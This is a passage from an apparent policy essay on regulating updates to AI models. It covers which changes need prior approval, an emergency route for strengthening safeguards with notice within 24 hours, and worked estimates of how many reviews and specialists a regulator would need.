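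Relaxing a threshold doesn't require prior approval here because officials couldn't refuse a new threshold without their own view of acceptable risk. This may make the fourth and fifth rows look inconsistent, since relaxing a threshold could do more harm than reorganising a committee. If legislators set a minimum, relaxing a threshold towards it could then require prior approval.

Several rows depend on the details. Monthly retraining belongs under an approved procedure only while the method stays the same. OpenAI's new training signal from users' ratings would have fallen outside a plan written for the old method, so officials would have received notice of it. They might not have picked it for review, because the company itself expected the effect to be subtle. The prompt row depends on the automated tests covering everything that feeds into the prompt, which would have mattered at xAI.

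The smaller model has to be compared with a version that someone has fully assessed, as in the FDA's plans, not just with the last one released.

### A route for emergencies

Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a model answer questions about making biological weapons. Even a week's wait for approval would be absurd. Aviation authorities in Greece and Kosovo already make room for urgent changes. An emergency route for AI could work as follows:

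1. The developer may use the route only to strengthen a safeguard, remove a tool, restrict access or restore a version that officials already know. It may not add capabilities in the same update.
2. A named manager makes the decision after a short set of tests that the developer fixed in advance.
3. The developer installs the fix and tells the regulator within 24 hours. It does so in confidence, because a public notice could show attackers where the weakness is.
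4. It keeps copies of the old and new versions, and monitors the new one for unexpected behaviour.
5. It completes a full assessment within 20 business days. If it misses that deadline, it must restrict the affected function until officials have decided what to do.

The 24 hours and 20 days are proposals, though 20 days is also the appropriate time for most evaluations under the Code. Missing the deadline in the fifth step shouldn't automatically bring back the old version, since that would reopen the hole the new version closed.

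The first step prevents most abuse, because a developer gains little from calling an ordinary launch an emergency if the launch can't include anything new. Officials could use a test from the European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. As Schnurr describes it, the test is whether a software update introduces new or greater risks, for instance by giving attackers a new way in.

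A fix can also do harm. A new filter that blocks every question about viruses could cut off a hospital laboratory during an outbreak, and hurried edits to a system prompt can have unintended effects. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than writing new instructions, unless the earlier version has the same weakness. If a developer uses the emergency route every few weeks, officials should ask why its normal tests keep missing these problems.

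### How many reviews would be open at once

The number of reviews in progress depends on how many changes qualify and how long each review takes. Suppose there are five developers, each makes one qualifying update a month, and each review takes 30 days, or about one month:

5 developers × 1 update a month × 1 month = 5 open reviews

If a review occupies four specialists full-time, the regulator needs 20. That is a realistic team, although AI companies compete for the same people. Broader triggers change the picture quickly:

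| What needs approval | Changes per developer each month | Open reviews | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major model updates | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Also new tools, larger computing budgets and wider access | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Also every edit to a prompt or filter | 20 | 100 | 400 |

These figures are invented, but their proportions matter more than their exact values. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated organisation had 45 staff. A regulator of that size could handle the first row and perhaps half of the second.

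Selective review reduces the load a lot. If officials received notice of all 100 monthly changes in the last row and picked one in ten for a full review, they would have ten reviews open and need 40 specialists. Reading every notice, at half a day each, would take another 50 working days a month, or between two and three more people. Approved procedures could reduce the load by a similar amount by keeping routine changes out of the queue, but officials would first have to review the procedures and later check that developers followed them.

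A small shortage of staff also causes growing delays. If five applications arrive each month and the regulator completes four, twelve will be waiting after a year. A developer that applies then will wait about three months while the regulator clears that backlog. Developers would respond by combining many changes in each application. That would shorten the queue but make each review harder, and if the new version then had problems, it would be less clear which change caused them.
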